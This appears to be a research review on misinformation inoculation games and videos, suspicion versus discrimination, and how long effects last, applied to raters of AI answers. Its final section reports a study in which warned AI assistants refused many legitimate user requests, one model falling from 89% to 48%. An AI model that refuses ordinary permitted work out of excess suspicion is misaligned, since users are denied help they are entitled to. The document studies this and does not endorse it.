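The game has six levels, each covering one technique: impersonating people or organisations, using emotional language, turning groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents, and trolling (provoking people into angry replies). The game rewards choices that use the technique and steers the player back after choices that don't. By the end, the player runs a small fake news empire and has a badge for each technique. The posts the player invents serve as the weakened dose.

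Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, randomly assigned about 200 people to play either *Bad News* or Tetris for 15 minutes. Before and after playing, everyone rated the reliability of 18 invented Twitter posts on a seven-point scale. Each post used one of the six techniques. Ratings fell by 0.45 points among *Bad News* players and by 0.09 among Tetris players (d = 0.60).

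People who had played *Bad News* also became more confident in their ratings (d = 0.52). Basol and colleagues point out that this happened only among those whose ratings had moved in the right direction. But they analysed only misleading posts, so a lower rating always counted as a move in the right direction. Someone who had become suspicious of everything would have counted as having improved, and would have felt more confident in their ratings.

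Roozenbeek and colleagues then tested whether the game protects people from techniques it doesn't teach. In one experiment, 1,216 players rated real examples of misinformation that used the six techniques, and their average rating fell from 2.58 to 2.22 (d = 0.37). In another, 972 players judged the accuracy of false headlines that used none of them, and the effect was much smaller (d = 0.10). This second experiment is one of the few direct tests of far transfer.

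### Inoculation by video

Videos reach more people than games because people only have to watch them. In 2022, Roozenbeek and other colleagues published tests of five short videos about manipulation techniques such as false dichotomies and scapegoating. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, viewers became better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. The researchers also ran videos as YouTube advertisements and, within a day, asked viewers to name the technique in a headline. Across 22,632 people, those who had seen a video did about 5% better than those who had not.

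The YouTube test measured whether viewers recognised a manipulation technique that was present, so it could not show whether they had also started to see manipulation in honest headlines. In *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues later tested videos about polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts on 1,583 people. Each video made people better at detecting the technique it covered. The fake-expert video is probably the closest to what raters need, because citations and an expert tone were among the most persuasive features in Fan and colleagues' study of AI explanations.

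### The objection that players only become more suspicious

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed data from five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. It used ROC curves, which separate discrimination from response bias. When the true and false items were comparable, players became more inclined to call any item false but no better at telling the two apart.

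Seabrooke and colleagues list this method's results for each experiment, and the table shows the results for six of them. Besides the studies by Basol and Roozenbeek, it includes the first evaluation of the game (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019), two experiments by Maertens and colleagues, and one in India by Iyengar and colleagues.

| Experiment | People | Gain in discrimination (d) | Rise in suspicion (d) |
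|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden | about 14,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Basol and colleagues | 198 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Maertens and colleagues, first experiment | 118 | 0.12 | 1.40 |
| Maertens and colleagues, second experiment | 110 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, first experiment | 1,216 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Iyengar and colleagues | 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Every rise in suspicion was statistically significant, but only the first and last gains in discrimination were. The critics attribute the first gain to the headlines used in the 2019 study. The true ones had been widely reported, so players rated them close to the top of the scale before the game and could hardly rate them differently afterwards, whatever the game had done to their judgement. The false ones were invented, and their ratings had plenty of room to fall.

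The gain in India was more convincing because the true headlines there did not have this problem, but the headlines shown after the game may have been easier than those shown before it. Seabrooke and colleagues varied the order of the two sets among 150 Indian participants. The chance of ranking a true headline above a false one (AUC) was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it.

This result supports only half of the objection, because overall suspicion did not rise significantly either. It rose slightly, and only among people who saw the headlines in the original order. Seabrooke and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of d = 0.30, so they might have missed a smaller one.

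*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence that inoculation raises suspicion without improving judgement. Four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada each repeated Basol and colleagues' experiment with new posts, with 353 participants in total. They used eight true posts and 24 false ones. The original experiment had used three true posts and 18 false ones, and had not reported how people rated the true ones. Playing *Bad News* lowered belief in false posts by d = 0.58, which confirms the original finding, but it also lowered belief in true posts by d = 0.51. Discrimination between true and false posts did not improve, and in a Bayesian test "no effect" was about eight times as likely as an effect.

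### How average ratings can hide a change in bias

Roozenbeek and colleagues included two true headlines in their first experiment. Ratings fell by 0.17 points for the true headlines and by 0.35 for the false ones. The gap between true and false therefore widened by 0.18 points, which they reported as better discernment. However, the same data give a gain in discrimination of only d = 0.02 in the table.

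Both calculations can be right, because the gap between averages also reflects response bias. Suppose a reader with a d′ of 1.5 rejects 31% of false headlines and 2% of true ones, a gap of 29 points. If the reader becomes much more suspicious while d′ stays at 1.5, the rates could rise to 69% and 16%. The gap is now 53 points, although the reader is no better at telling the two kinds of headline apart.

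Seabrooke and colleagues suggest several reasons why *Bad News* might fail to improve discrimination. The game spends little time on what true news looks like. The techniques it teaches may also occur in honest reporting, as a study of polarisation in newspaper coverage of COVID-19 found. And people seem to judge headlines mostly by intuition, which explicit rules may not improve.

The second reason is the most worrying for raters of AI answers, because a right answer can include a citation or a neat comparison of the options as easily as a wrong one can.

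### Two pooled analyses with opposite results

The proponents replied with a much larger analysis. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general. They conclude that inoculation is ready for large-scale use.

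All 33 experiments came from the proponents' own research group. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, praises the analysis for its open data and preregistration and says it moved him towards believing inoculation works. But he warns that a flaw shared by all the experiments would not average out. If their false items had clearer signs of falsehood than real misinformation does, people could learn to spot those signs without getting much better at judging real news. In that case, 33 similar studies would not deserve 33 times the weight of one independent study that disagreed. Stafford raises this only as a possibility and has no evidence of such a flaw.

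A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reaches the opposite conclusion from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Inoculation, media literacy lessons and an exercise in writing letters to older relatives all made people more likely to call information false, but no better at telling true information from false. Only paying people for correct answers improved that ability, and it did not make them more suspicious.

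The preprint's total of 30,530 people is comparable to that of Simchon and colleagues' analysis, but most of them received no inoculation. According to the preprint's supplement, 13,343 were in control groups and 7,894 had media literacy lessons, while 2,711 received inoculation alone and 1,466 received it with feedback. The preprint's first analysis covered 19,260 people, of whom 729 were in the inoculation group. The preprint is therefore much better evidence about media literacy than about inoculation.

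An earlier meta-analysis doesn't settle the matter. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, combined 42 studies with 42,530 people and found that inoculation improved discernment, which is how well people tell misinformation from real information. But only 12 of the studies reported discernment, while 31 reported how credible people found misinformation. Seabrooke and colleagues add that, in the studies both teams analysed, Lu and colleagues' figures mostly show lower trust in real news after inoculation.

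### How items and statistics could produce the disagreement

The two sides partly disagree about what a test should contain. Roozenbeek and colleagues explain that researchers usually chose misleading posts for using a technique from the game rather than for being false, and that some of the posts were partly true. People can improve on such a test by learning to recognise the techniques, but that skill helps much less if the test uses headlines that are simply false. Whether a test shows a gain could therefore depend on which kind of item the researchers prefer.

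The critics' kind of test is the relevant one for raters of AI answers, because raters have to decide whether an answer is correct, and they can't tell that just from how polite or manipulative it is.

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested how well people judged four kinds of climate statement: true and false ones that supported action, and true and false ones that favoured delay. An inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements that favoured delay (d = 0.11), but did not meaningfully change their judgement of the other three kinds. This is evidence against a general rise in suspicion, which would have made people doubt the true statements more. However, the benefit did not extend to false statements that supported action.

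The number of true and false items also matters. Many tests of *Bad News* contained only two or three true headlines. With two true headlines and six false ones, a person's AUC is based on 12 pairs, and reversing the order of one pair changes it by 0.08. Graham and colleagues' 8 true and 24 false posts give 192 pairs. Noise in the shorter test could easily hide a small real gain, and one unusual true headline could produce a spurious gain.

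A test made up mostly of false items may also encourage suspicion by itself. Graham and colleagues found that people leaned towards disbelief even before they played anything, and suggest that this may have been justified, since three quarters of the posts were false. Tetris players became slightly more suspicious on the second test, but *Bad News* players became much more suspicious, so the test can't be the whole explanation.

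The statistical methods differ too. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated discrimination from every point on the rating scale and compared it before and after the game. Simchon and colleagues fitted one hierarchical model that pools data from all the experiments. Such a model can detect an average gain too small to show up in a single experiment with a hundred or so people.

The preprint reduced every scale to two categories, true and false. On scales with a middle point, it treated middle ratings as missing and excluded participants with missing values, which removed 27.68% of participants. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), the registered plan for another meta-analysis, also drops middle ratings, so the choice is not unusual, but it can distort the result. Suppose someone rates a true headline 5 out of 7 and a false one 4, and after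 training lowers both by a point. The true headline is still rated one point higher, so discrimination hasn't changed. But because ratings of 4 are dropped, the person's only verdict before training is a correct one on the true headline, and the only verdict afterwards is a correct one on the false headline.

Greater statistical power could explain why Simchon and colleagues found a gain in discrimination where smaller studies found none, but not why they didn't find the rise in suspicion. That rise was large enough to show up clearly in experiments with 110 people, so a pooled analysis of 37,025 should have detected it easily if it were typical. Either it is not typical of inoculation, perhaps because videos and newer versions of the games produce less of it, or the two methods measure bias differently. An independent group could settle this by applying both methods to the same data and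 then to new experiments with equal numbers of true and false items.

### How much harm extra suspicion does

The two sides also disagree about how harmful a rise in suspicion would be. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting the truth can do more damage than believing a falsehood. A person who doubts the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines may refuse one, whereas a person who believes that 5G masts cause the disease may at worst damage one of the masts.

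Leder and colleagues, who include several of the game's developers, call the warning of "devastating consequences" hyperbolic. They point out that someone who lowers their rating of a true headline from 6.5 to 6 out of 7 still trusts it, and that people in every study continued to rate real news above false news. They also cite British research in which belief in fake news was associated with lower regional vaccine uptake, while belief in real news made no difference.

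Their point about 6.5 and 6 is fair for newspaper readers and for raters who choose the better of two answers. It is less reassuring for raters who accept or reject single answers from a model that is usually right.

### Feedback exercises after the game

Leder and colleagues tested whether practice on headlines with known answers would correct players' suspicion. This combines inoculation with the kind of feedback that organisers give on gold items.

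In their first experiment, 191 people rated nine misleading posts and three real ones, played *Bad News*, and then rated 12 different posts. A randomly chosen half of the participants also named the technique in each of these new posts, and then learned whether the post was real and whether their rating had been right. A week later, everyone rated the first 12 posts again, still without having been told which were real. Compared with the other half, participants who had received feedback lowered their ratings of misleading posts by a further 0.56 standard deviations and raised their ratings of real ones by 1.03.

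The feedback praised people only for ratings near the ends of the scale, so some of this effect may have come from a habit of giving extreme ratings. The second experiment, with 312 people in Britain, therefore compared three kinds of feedback. The table shows how much more each group's ratings changed after a week than those of people who had only played the game.

| Feedback after each post | Misleading posts | Real posts |
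|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | −0.35 | +0.47 |
| Right or wrong, with the technique | −0.21 | +0.41 |
| Right or wrong, with the ideal extreme rating | −0.71 | +0.74 |

As suspected, showing people the ideal extreme rating had the largest effect, but Leder and colleagues consider it impractical because it rewards black-and-white thinking. More surprisingly, feedback that asked people to identify the technique did not reliably improve their judgement of misleading posts, and its effect was smaller than that of telling people whether they were right. Leder and colleagues suggest that people may have concentrated on guessing the technique instead of judging the post. An organiser who asks raters to label the persuasive device in each AI answer could run into the same problem.

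They then added short feedback exercises to the public versions of *Bad News* and *Harmony Square*, a similar game in which the player disrupts a peaceful town. After the game, players judged four or five headlines and received an explanation of each. Players who called a real headline misleading saw a warning against being too sceptical. The table shows how much players improved from start to end.

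| Game | Test items | Players with feedback | Gap between average ratings (d) | AUC (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square* | 4 false, 4 true | 302 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| *Bad News* | 6 false, 2 true | 930 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| *Bad News* | 4 false, 4 true, from a standard test | 419 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| *Bad News* | same items as *Harmony Square* | 882 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The gain in AUC for the standard test was not statistically significant. The choice of items also matters a lot, since one set of headlines in the three *Bad News* rows gave an effect three times as large as the others. On every set, the gap between average ratings makes the exercise look more successful than AUC does.

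Most of the improvement with feedback came from higher ratings of real news. In the *Harmony Square* experiment, players without feedback rated real headlines lower after the game (d = 0.32), while players with feedback rated them higher (d = 0.57). Ratings of false headlines fell less with feedback than without it. The feedback exercise therefore seems to have worked mainly by undoing the suspicion the game created. Players were not randomly assigned to feedback. The researchers switched the exercise on and off for weeks at a time, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

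Seabrooke and colleagues describe the exercise as useful at one point in their article, but in their conclusion they call its effect negligible. "Negligible" fairly describes two of the four results, but it is harsh for the 0.19 and doesn't fit the gain in *Harmony Square*, which is missing from their list because the list covers only *Bad News*.

They make the same judgement about a study of 516 Swedish pupils by Axelsson and colleagues, in which AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after the pupils played *Bad News*. Seabrooke and colleagues give the effect as d = 0.06, which is inconsistent with that rise. A rise of 0.04 would give d = 0.06 only if the standard deviation were about 0.67, and scores between 0 and 1 that average about 0.9 can't have a standard deviation even half that large. The effect must have been larger than d = 0.06, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether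 the game caused it.

Leder and colleagues did not test the feedback exercise without the game, so their experiments can't show whether inoculation contributed to the result. An earlier experiment by Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues came closer to isolating its effect by assigning 282 people to *Bad News*, to one of two versions of practice with feedback on true and false headlines, or to no training. No group was better than the others at telling true from false among new headlines.

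Practice has worked better with images. Seabrooke and colleagues mention that, in their own work, practice markedly improved people's ability to tell real faces from AI-generated ones. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) compared five short trainings, including practice with feedback and written or visual guides to the signs of a fake, on 1,200 Americans. The trainings improved recognition of fake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real ones. But fake images may contain visible flaws that people can learn to look for, and persuasive wrong answers often have no such flaws.

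## How long inoculation lasts

Raters may need to apply a lesson weeks after training, but most inoculation experiments test people within minutes. Of the 42 studies in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, the meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, 35 measured the effect immediately. Inoculation lowered belief in misinformation by d = 0.37 in immediate tests, 0.43 after a week and 0.19 after two weeks or more. These differences were not statistically significant, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the effect may last. But only three studies of belief in misinformation waited two weeks or more, so the analysis could easily have missed a real decline.

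### A message, a game and a video over one month

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 11,759 Americans on how the effect of inoculation declines. The researchers tested people immediately after the lesson, about ten days later and about 30 days later. Some people also received a booster, a repeat or reminder of the lesson, at about ten days.

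In the first experiment, some of the 1,825 participants read a message that stated the scientific consensus on climate change and prepared them for misinformation about it, while the others sorted words. Everyone later read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, then estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate. The right answer is 97%. When the petition came straight after the message, the average estimate rose from 85% to 92%. Among people who had only sorted words, it fell from 84% to 80%.

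The table shows how much better the trained groups did than the untrained ones in three of the experiments. The rows use different outcomes, so it makes more sense to compare how the effects changed over time than how large they were.

| Lesson | Immediately (d) | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written message | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
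| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| 30-second video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The message lost about half its effect in the first eight days and much less in the following three weeks. If an effect shrinks at a constant rate k, its size after t days is:

d(t) = d(0) × e^(−kt)

The fall from 0.74 to 0.38 in eight days gives a k of about 0.08. At that rate, only 0.07 would have been left after 29 days, but the measured effect was 0.28. Three points can't establish the exact shape of the curve, but they suggest that the loss slows over time.

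The booster in this experiment repeated the original message. People who read it twice did clearly better after 29 days than people who had never read it, but not significantly better than people who had read it once (d = 0.19). The experiment doesn't establish that the second reading helped. It also provides little evidence about transfer, because the lesson and the test were about the same fact.

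In the second experiment, 674 people rated misleading posts after playing *Bad News* or doing a control task. The game's effect was no longer significant after nine days (p = 0.061). After 29 days, there were no significant differences among people who had played once, people who had also played a five-minute booster game, and the control group. The effect may still have persisted, because the groups averaged 135 people instead of the planned 220, and a Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence for no effect.

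The other three experiments used a video about emotionally manipulative language. Participants rated how manipulative ten posts about news stories were. The researchers had written a manipulative and a neutral post for each story, and each participant saw one of the two at random. A participant's score was the difference between their average ratings of the manipulative and neutral posts. In the first video experiment, with 2,219 people, a 30-second video worked as well as one lasting almost two minutes.

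The evidence on how long the videos work is mixed. Maertens and colleagues report that the effect lost significance within two weeks without a booster, but in the last experiment, with 2,220 people, more than three quarters of it remained after 29 days. They suggest that the effect lasted longer because everyone in the last experiment took a test right after the video. In the first video experiment, each person took only one test, either right after the video or two weeks later.

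In the last experiment, 60% of the people who took the first test did not complete the later parts on time. Dropout was similar across the groups, so it probably did not cause the effect, but the people who stayed may have been more conscientious than most and remembered more.

### Do people forget the lesson or stop caring?

The warning in an inoculation is meant to motivate people to defend their beliefs, so the protection might fade because they lose that motivation. Or they may still want to resist manipulation but forget how to recognise it. Another warning about the danger might restore lost motivation, but people who have forgotten the content need to be taught it again.

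Maertens and colleagues measured both memory and motivation. Their memory test had 12 questions about the lesson, such as which example the video had used. To measure motivation, they asked people how much they agreed with three statements, including one that thinking about misinformation "motivates me to resist misinformation".

In the message and game experiments, people given a booster remembered more after 29 days than people given one lesson (d = 0.74 and 0.54). Motivation did not differ significantly between any of the groups, including the untrained ones, so it can't easily explain why trained people in the message experiment still did better than untrained people at that point.

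The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate variable. Let a be the amount by which training raises memory scores, and b the improvement in judgement that goes with each extra point of memory among people with the same training. The total effect then divides into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + a × b

Suppose training raises memory by two points, each point goes with a 0.1 improvement in judgement, and training improves judgement by 0.25 in total. Memory would then account for 0.20 of the improvement, leaving a direct effect of 0.05. In the last video experiment, memory and motivation together accounted for the whole effect. Across the five experiments, memory consistently best predicted how well people did. Maertens and colleagues conclude that motivation helps people learn and remember the lesson, but that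 memory mainly determines how long the effect lasts.

This analysis cannot prove that remembering the lesson caused the better judgements. The researchers assigned the training at random, so *a* is a causal effect, but they could not randomly assign how well people remembered it. Attentive people may remember more of a video and also read posts more carefully. In that case, attention would make *b* positive even if memory had no effect.

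The boosters in the last video experiment are a better test because the researchers assigned them at random. After nine days, inoculated participants saw an unrelated video, the original video again, or one of two new videos. One new video warned people about manipulation without explaining how it works, and the other explained the technique without the warning or the emotional music. The last two columns compare each group with inoculated people who saw the unrelated video.

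| Second video | Effect on judgement after 29 days (d) | Gain in memory (d) | Gain in motivation (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.23 | – | – |
| Warning only | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Original video again | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Explanation only | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The explanation worked best, though Maertens and colleagues don't emphasize its lead. On average, it was 0.30 points ahead of the unrelated video on the rating scale. That is about three times the standard error for groups of this size, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

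The warning had almost no effect, but it also failed to raise motivation, so the experiment can't show what more motivation would have done. In the study's *Peer Review File*, John Banas, who co-wrote the 2010 meta-analysis of inoculation, doubted that the warning could have worked as a booster, because it gave people nothing to think through.

Two results in the table don't fit the memory account well. Repeating the original video improved memory at least as much as the explanation did but hardly improved judgement, and the booster game improved memory without clearly improving judgement. Forgetting is still a better explanation than lost motivation, but people can evidently score well on questions about a lesson without using it. To find out whether raters still benefit from a course, an organiser should therefore have them judge new answers instead of quizzing them about the course.

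### A test after the lesson is also practice

Researchers usually measure decay by testing the same people several times. But each test makes people recall and apply the lesson, which may slow the decay that the researchers are trying to measure.

Maertens and three colleagues had found signs of this in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), where people played either *Bad News* or Tetris. In one experiment, participants took tests at regular intervals, and the effect remained stable for at least three months. In another, they took a test right after the game and no more until two months later, when the effect was no longer significant. A third experiment ruled out that players had just memorised their answers to particular headlines.

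*Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2020) contains the average reliability ratings. The table shows the *Bad News* players' ratings.

| Headlines and test schedule | Before the game | Right after | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading, regular tests for three months | 3.29 | 2.68 | 2.49 |
| Misleading, no tests for two months | 3.14 | 2.64 | 2.90 |
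| True, regular tests for three months | 5.71 | 5.30 | 5.18 |
| True, no tests for two months | 4.62 | 4.23 | 4.60 |

Tetris players' ratings also drifted down a little. With that drift subtracted, the inoculation game lowered ratings of misleading headlines by 0.53 points in the experiment with regular tests, and all of that drop remained after three months. In the other experiment, the initial drop was 0.42 points and only 0.15 remained.

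The game also made people trust true headlines less, but that effect seems to have worn off in both experiments. By the last test, the difference from Tetris players had shrunk from 0.43 points to 0.15 with regular tests, and had disappeared without them. If this is right, some of the unwanted suspicion fades sooner than the distrust of misleading headlines. The evidence is weak, though, because each experiment used only three true headlines and the researchers consider that measure unreliable.

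*Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) directly examined the effect of a single test. In the first experiment, with 503 people, some participants judged social media posts right after watching an inoculation video. Two days later, they were still better than an untrained group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42). People who had watched the same video but skipped the first test were no better than the untrained group (d = 0.01). Another experiment, with 673 people and a game instead of a video, gave very similar results, and the immediate test also strengthened memory of the lesson.

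If a durability study tests everyone immediately after the lesson and finds an effect a month later, it has therefore measured the effect of the lesson plus a practice session. Most people who watch an inoculation video online get only the lesson. An organiser can give raters the practice too, by including a test in the course.

However, the players who lost most of the effect over two months had taken a test right after the game, so one immediate test does not fully preserve it. *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2022) describes another study, which evaluated *Bad Vaxx*, a 15-minute game about vaccine misinformation that ended with a feedback exercise. Players also wrote a message to help others avoid being misled, which let them rehearse the lesson again. Each participant then took one test on a randomly chosen day in the following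 month.

The effect was d = 0.76 over the first ten days and about 0.3 after that, when it was no longer significant. People who played again after ten days still showed a significant effect in the last third of the month. The exact sizes deserve little weight, because only 46 people contributed to the first figure and the estimated effect of this booster rose from 0.43 to 1.13 over time, which is more likely to be noise than a real increase.

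The study also tested whether trained people could pass on what they had learned. People who read a player's message did not do significantly better than people who had read nothing (d = 0.13). An organiser probably can't save money by training a few raters and asking them to write advice for the rest.

### Scheduling reminders for raters

Participants in these experiments estimated a fact about climate scientists, rated the reliability of misleading posts, or rated how manipulative a post was. None of them judged an AI answer. The post ratings measured whether people recognise manipulation, which is a different skill from judging whether an answer is correct.

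In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) count some technically true headlines as misinformation. Their example implied, without evidence, that a COVID-19 vaccine had killed a doctor. A rater judging only whether each statement was correct would have to accept that headline. The decay curves are therefore a better guide to how quickly a lesson's effect fades than to how much the lesson would help raters.

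With that reservation, the results suggest testing raters on new examples right after the lesson and giving the first reminder within about a week, before most of the effect fades. The reminder should explain the techniques again, preferably with new examples, because a general warning to be careful added almost nothing. It can be short, since the 30-second video worked as well as the longer one.

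It is less clear what should happen after the first month. In the 2025 experiments, people received at most one booster, and the last test came about three weeks later. When a reviewer objected to calling 30 days "long-term", Maertens and colleagues used their theory of memory to predict that more than five boosters would very probably maintain the effect for many months. The closest evidence for this prediction is the group of 58 players who kept the effect for three months with regular tests.

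Ordinary rating work may also serve as practice, as it seems to for essay raters who score every day. But raters who accept a persuasive wrong answer and never learn of the mistake are practising the wrong judgement. Gold items with feedback could prevent this and act as reminders. To find out how often raters need them, an organiser could randomly assign raters to wait one, four or eight weeks for their next set, then compare how well each group tells right answers from wrong ones in a new set.

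## Inoculation against AI-written falsehoods and AI persuaders

Most inoculation experiments used posts and headlines written by people. Raters of AI answers read text written by a model, sometimes in a conversation where the model can respond to their doubts. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argued that students need to experience AI failures to learn to resist them, but described the idea as untested. That year, several groups published tests of lessons, warnings and labels against AI-written falsehoods and AI persuaders.

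### A briefing on how false claims persuade

Guo and colleagues first identified which persuasion strategies were worth teaching. They collected 214,646 claims in 51 languages that 236 fact-checking organisations had examined between 2019 and 2024. GPT-4o listed up to five tactics in each claim, and two researchers sorted the resulting 28,000 labels into 48 strategies and 13 broader groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of claims, and appeals to fear in 30%. Distorted information was far more common than invented information. Conspiracy theories tended to appear alongside invented information and appeals to fear in all 15 languages with at least 3,000 claims.

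They then tested a briefing based on this map with 749 American adults. Each person rated 20 short claims for believability on a seven-point scale. Seven were true and came from news outlets and official sources. GPT-4o wrote the other 13, which were false. The claims concerned recent events such as the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore.

The full briefing described the 13 groups of strategies, how common each one was and which ones tended to appear together. Participants who received it practised spotting the strategies in three claims, with feedback. They then read a reminder that a persuasion strategy shows how someone presents a claim, but does not prove that the claim is false. Other participants were randomly assigned to receive only the strategies, only the reminder, a question asking them to consider accuracy, or no briefing.

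| Briefing | Average rating of true claims | Average rating of false claims | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy question | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 | 0.78 |
| Reminder only | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 | 0.76 |
| Strategies only | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 | 0.79 |
| Strategies and reminder | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 | 0.80 |

Compared with no briefing, the full briefing widened the gap between true and false claims by 0.23 points (d = 0.15), which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.58, so the briefing may have had a worthwhile effect that the trial was too small to confirm. The rise in AUC was just significant (p = .047) after the researchers removed three people who had entered through a leaked link with invented identities. They had good reason to do so, but p was .20 with those three included, and a result that depends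 on three people out of 752 deserves little weight.

The briefing helped more with unfamiliar claims. It widened the gap by 0.42 points (interval 0.03 to 0.80) on topics that people said they had known little about, and by 0.04 on familiar ones. Guo and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, and the difference was clearly significant. They suggest that people who lack the facts rely more on how a claim is presented, so a lesson about presentation gives them a basis for judging it. However, people rated their familiarity after the briefing, so it may have affected which topics they called unfamiliar.

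Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, so the briefing did not have the side effect that critics found with *Bad News*. But 15% of people in the two groups that learned the strategies dropped out, compared with 8% in the others, and those who stayed may have been more patient. People also showed little sign of using the lesson. When they explained their ratings of false claims, those with the full briefing named a strategy from it 4.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% for those without a briefing.

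### Why the reminder matters

A strategy is evidence against a claim only if it is more common in false claims than in true ones. Bayes' rule shows how much a rater should change their mind after noticing it:

odds of false after = odds of false before × P(strategy | false) / P(strategy | true)

For appeals to authority, the map suggests that the top of the fraction is about 65%. If 65% of true claims also appeal to authority, the fraction is 1 and the appeal should not change the rater's mind. If only 26% do, the odds that the claim is false rise by a factor of 2.5. Fact-checkers had rated just 4.3% of the mapped claims true, so the map provides little information about the bottom of the fraction. A rater who treated every appeal to authority as a warning sign would have marked down one of the true claims in the experiment, which was that the FBI had reported a 4.5% fall in violent crime.

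Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to language models acting as raters. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate 40 true and 240 false claims in the roles of 50 Americans. Without a briefing, its average ratings of true and false claims differed by 0.77 points. The full briefing widened this to 2.06, a far larger gain than people made. The researchers repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares the two models, using only the false claims on which each model reported no factual knowledge to rely on.

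| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini, gap | GPT-4o-mini, AUC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, gap | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy question | 0.24 | 0.59 | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| Reminder only | 0.41 | 0.63 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Strategies only | 1.30 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Strategies and reminder | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.96 | 0.81 |

Learning the strategies without the reminder made Gemini's judgement worse. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false ones stayed at 4.38. With the reminder added, its rating of true claims rose to 5.40 and its rating of false ones fell to 3.44. This is consistent with Gemini having treated persuasive wording as a sign of falsehood until it was reminded not to.

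The evidence for the reminder comes mainly from Gemini. For GPT-4o-mini, adding it to the strategies widened the gap but barely changed AUC, so it mostly spread the ratings further apart. People who learned the strategies without the reminder trusted true claims as much as anyone else. The models' version also told them to judge plausibility separately from style and to be sceptical only of claims that were both persuasive in style and implausible, so it was more than a reminder. Still, a reminder adds only a sentence or two to a course, and it fits earlier experiments by Pennycook and colleagues (2024), in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people tell true from false only when they were also asked to think about accuracy.

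### Warned models that refuse honest requests

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Belief* that an AI rater can also become too suspicious. They tested five language models as assistants that could make payments, submit forms and send messages in a simulation. Each model read a notice, rated its credibility, and then received a user's request to act on it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the 196 false notices, and the researchers paired each with a legitimate one.

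In some trials, the models first received a short warning about misinformation. In others, they received a full inoculation, which did no better than the warning alone in the main test. The table shows how the warning affected three of the models. The last two columns give d′ for their actions, counting a failure to act as a rejection.

| Model | Acted on false notices, before and after warning | Acted on legitimate notices, before and after warning | d′ before | d′ after |
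|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75%, 53% | 96%, 78% | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72%, 52% | 99%, 92% | 1.74 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29%, 7% | 89%, 48% | 1.78 | 1.43 |

The warning prevented many harmful actions, but d′ fell in all three models. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from carrying out nine in ten legitimate requests to fewer than half. The estimates of the decline in d′ are imprecise, particularly for Gemma, because a small error in a rate close to 100% changes d′ a lot. Still, there is no sign that the warning helped the models choose which notices to act on.

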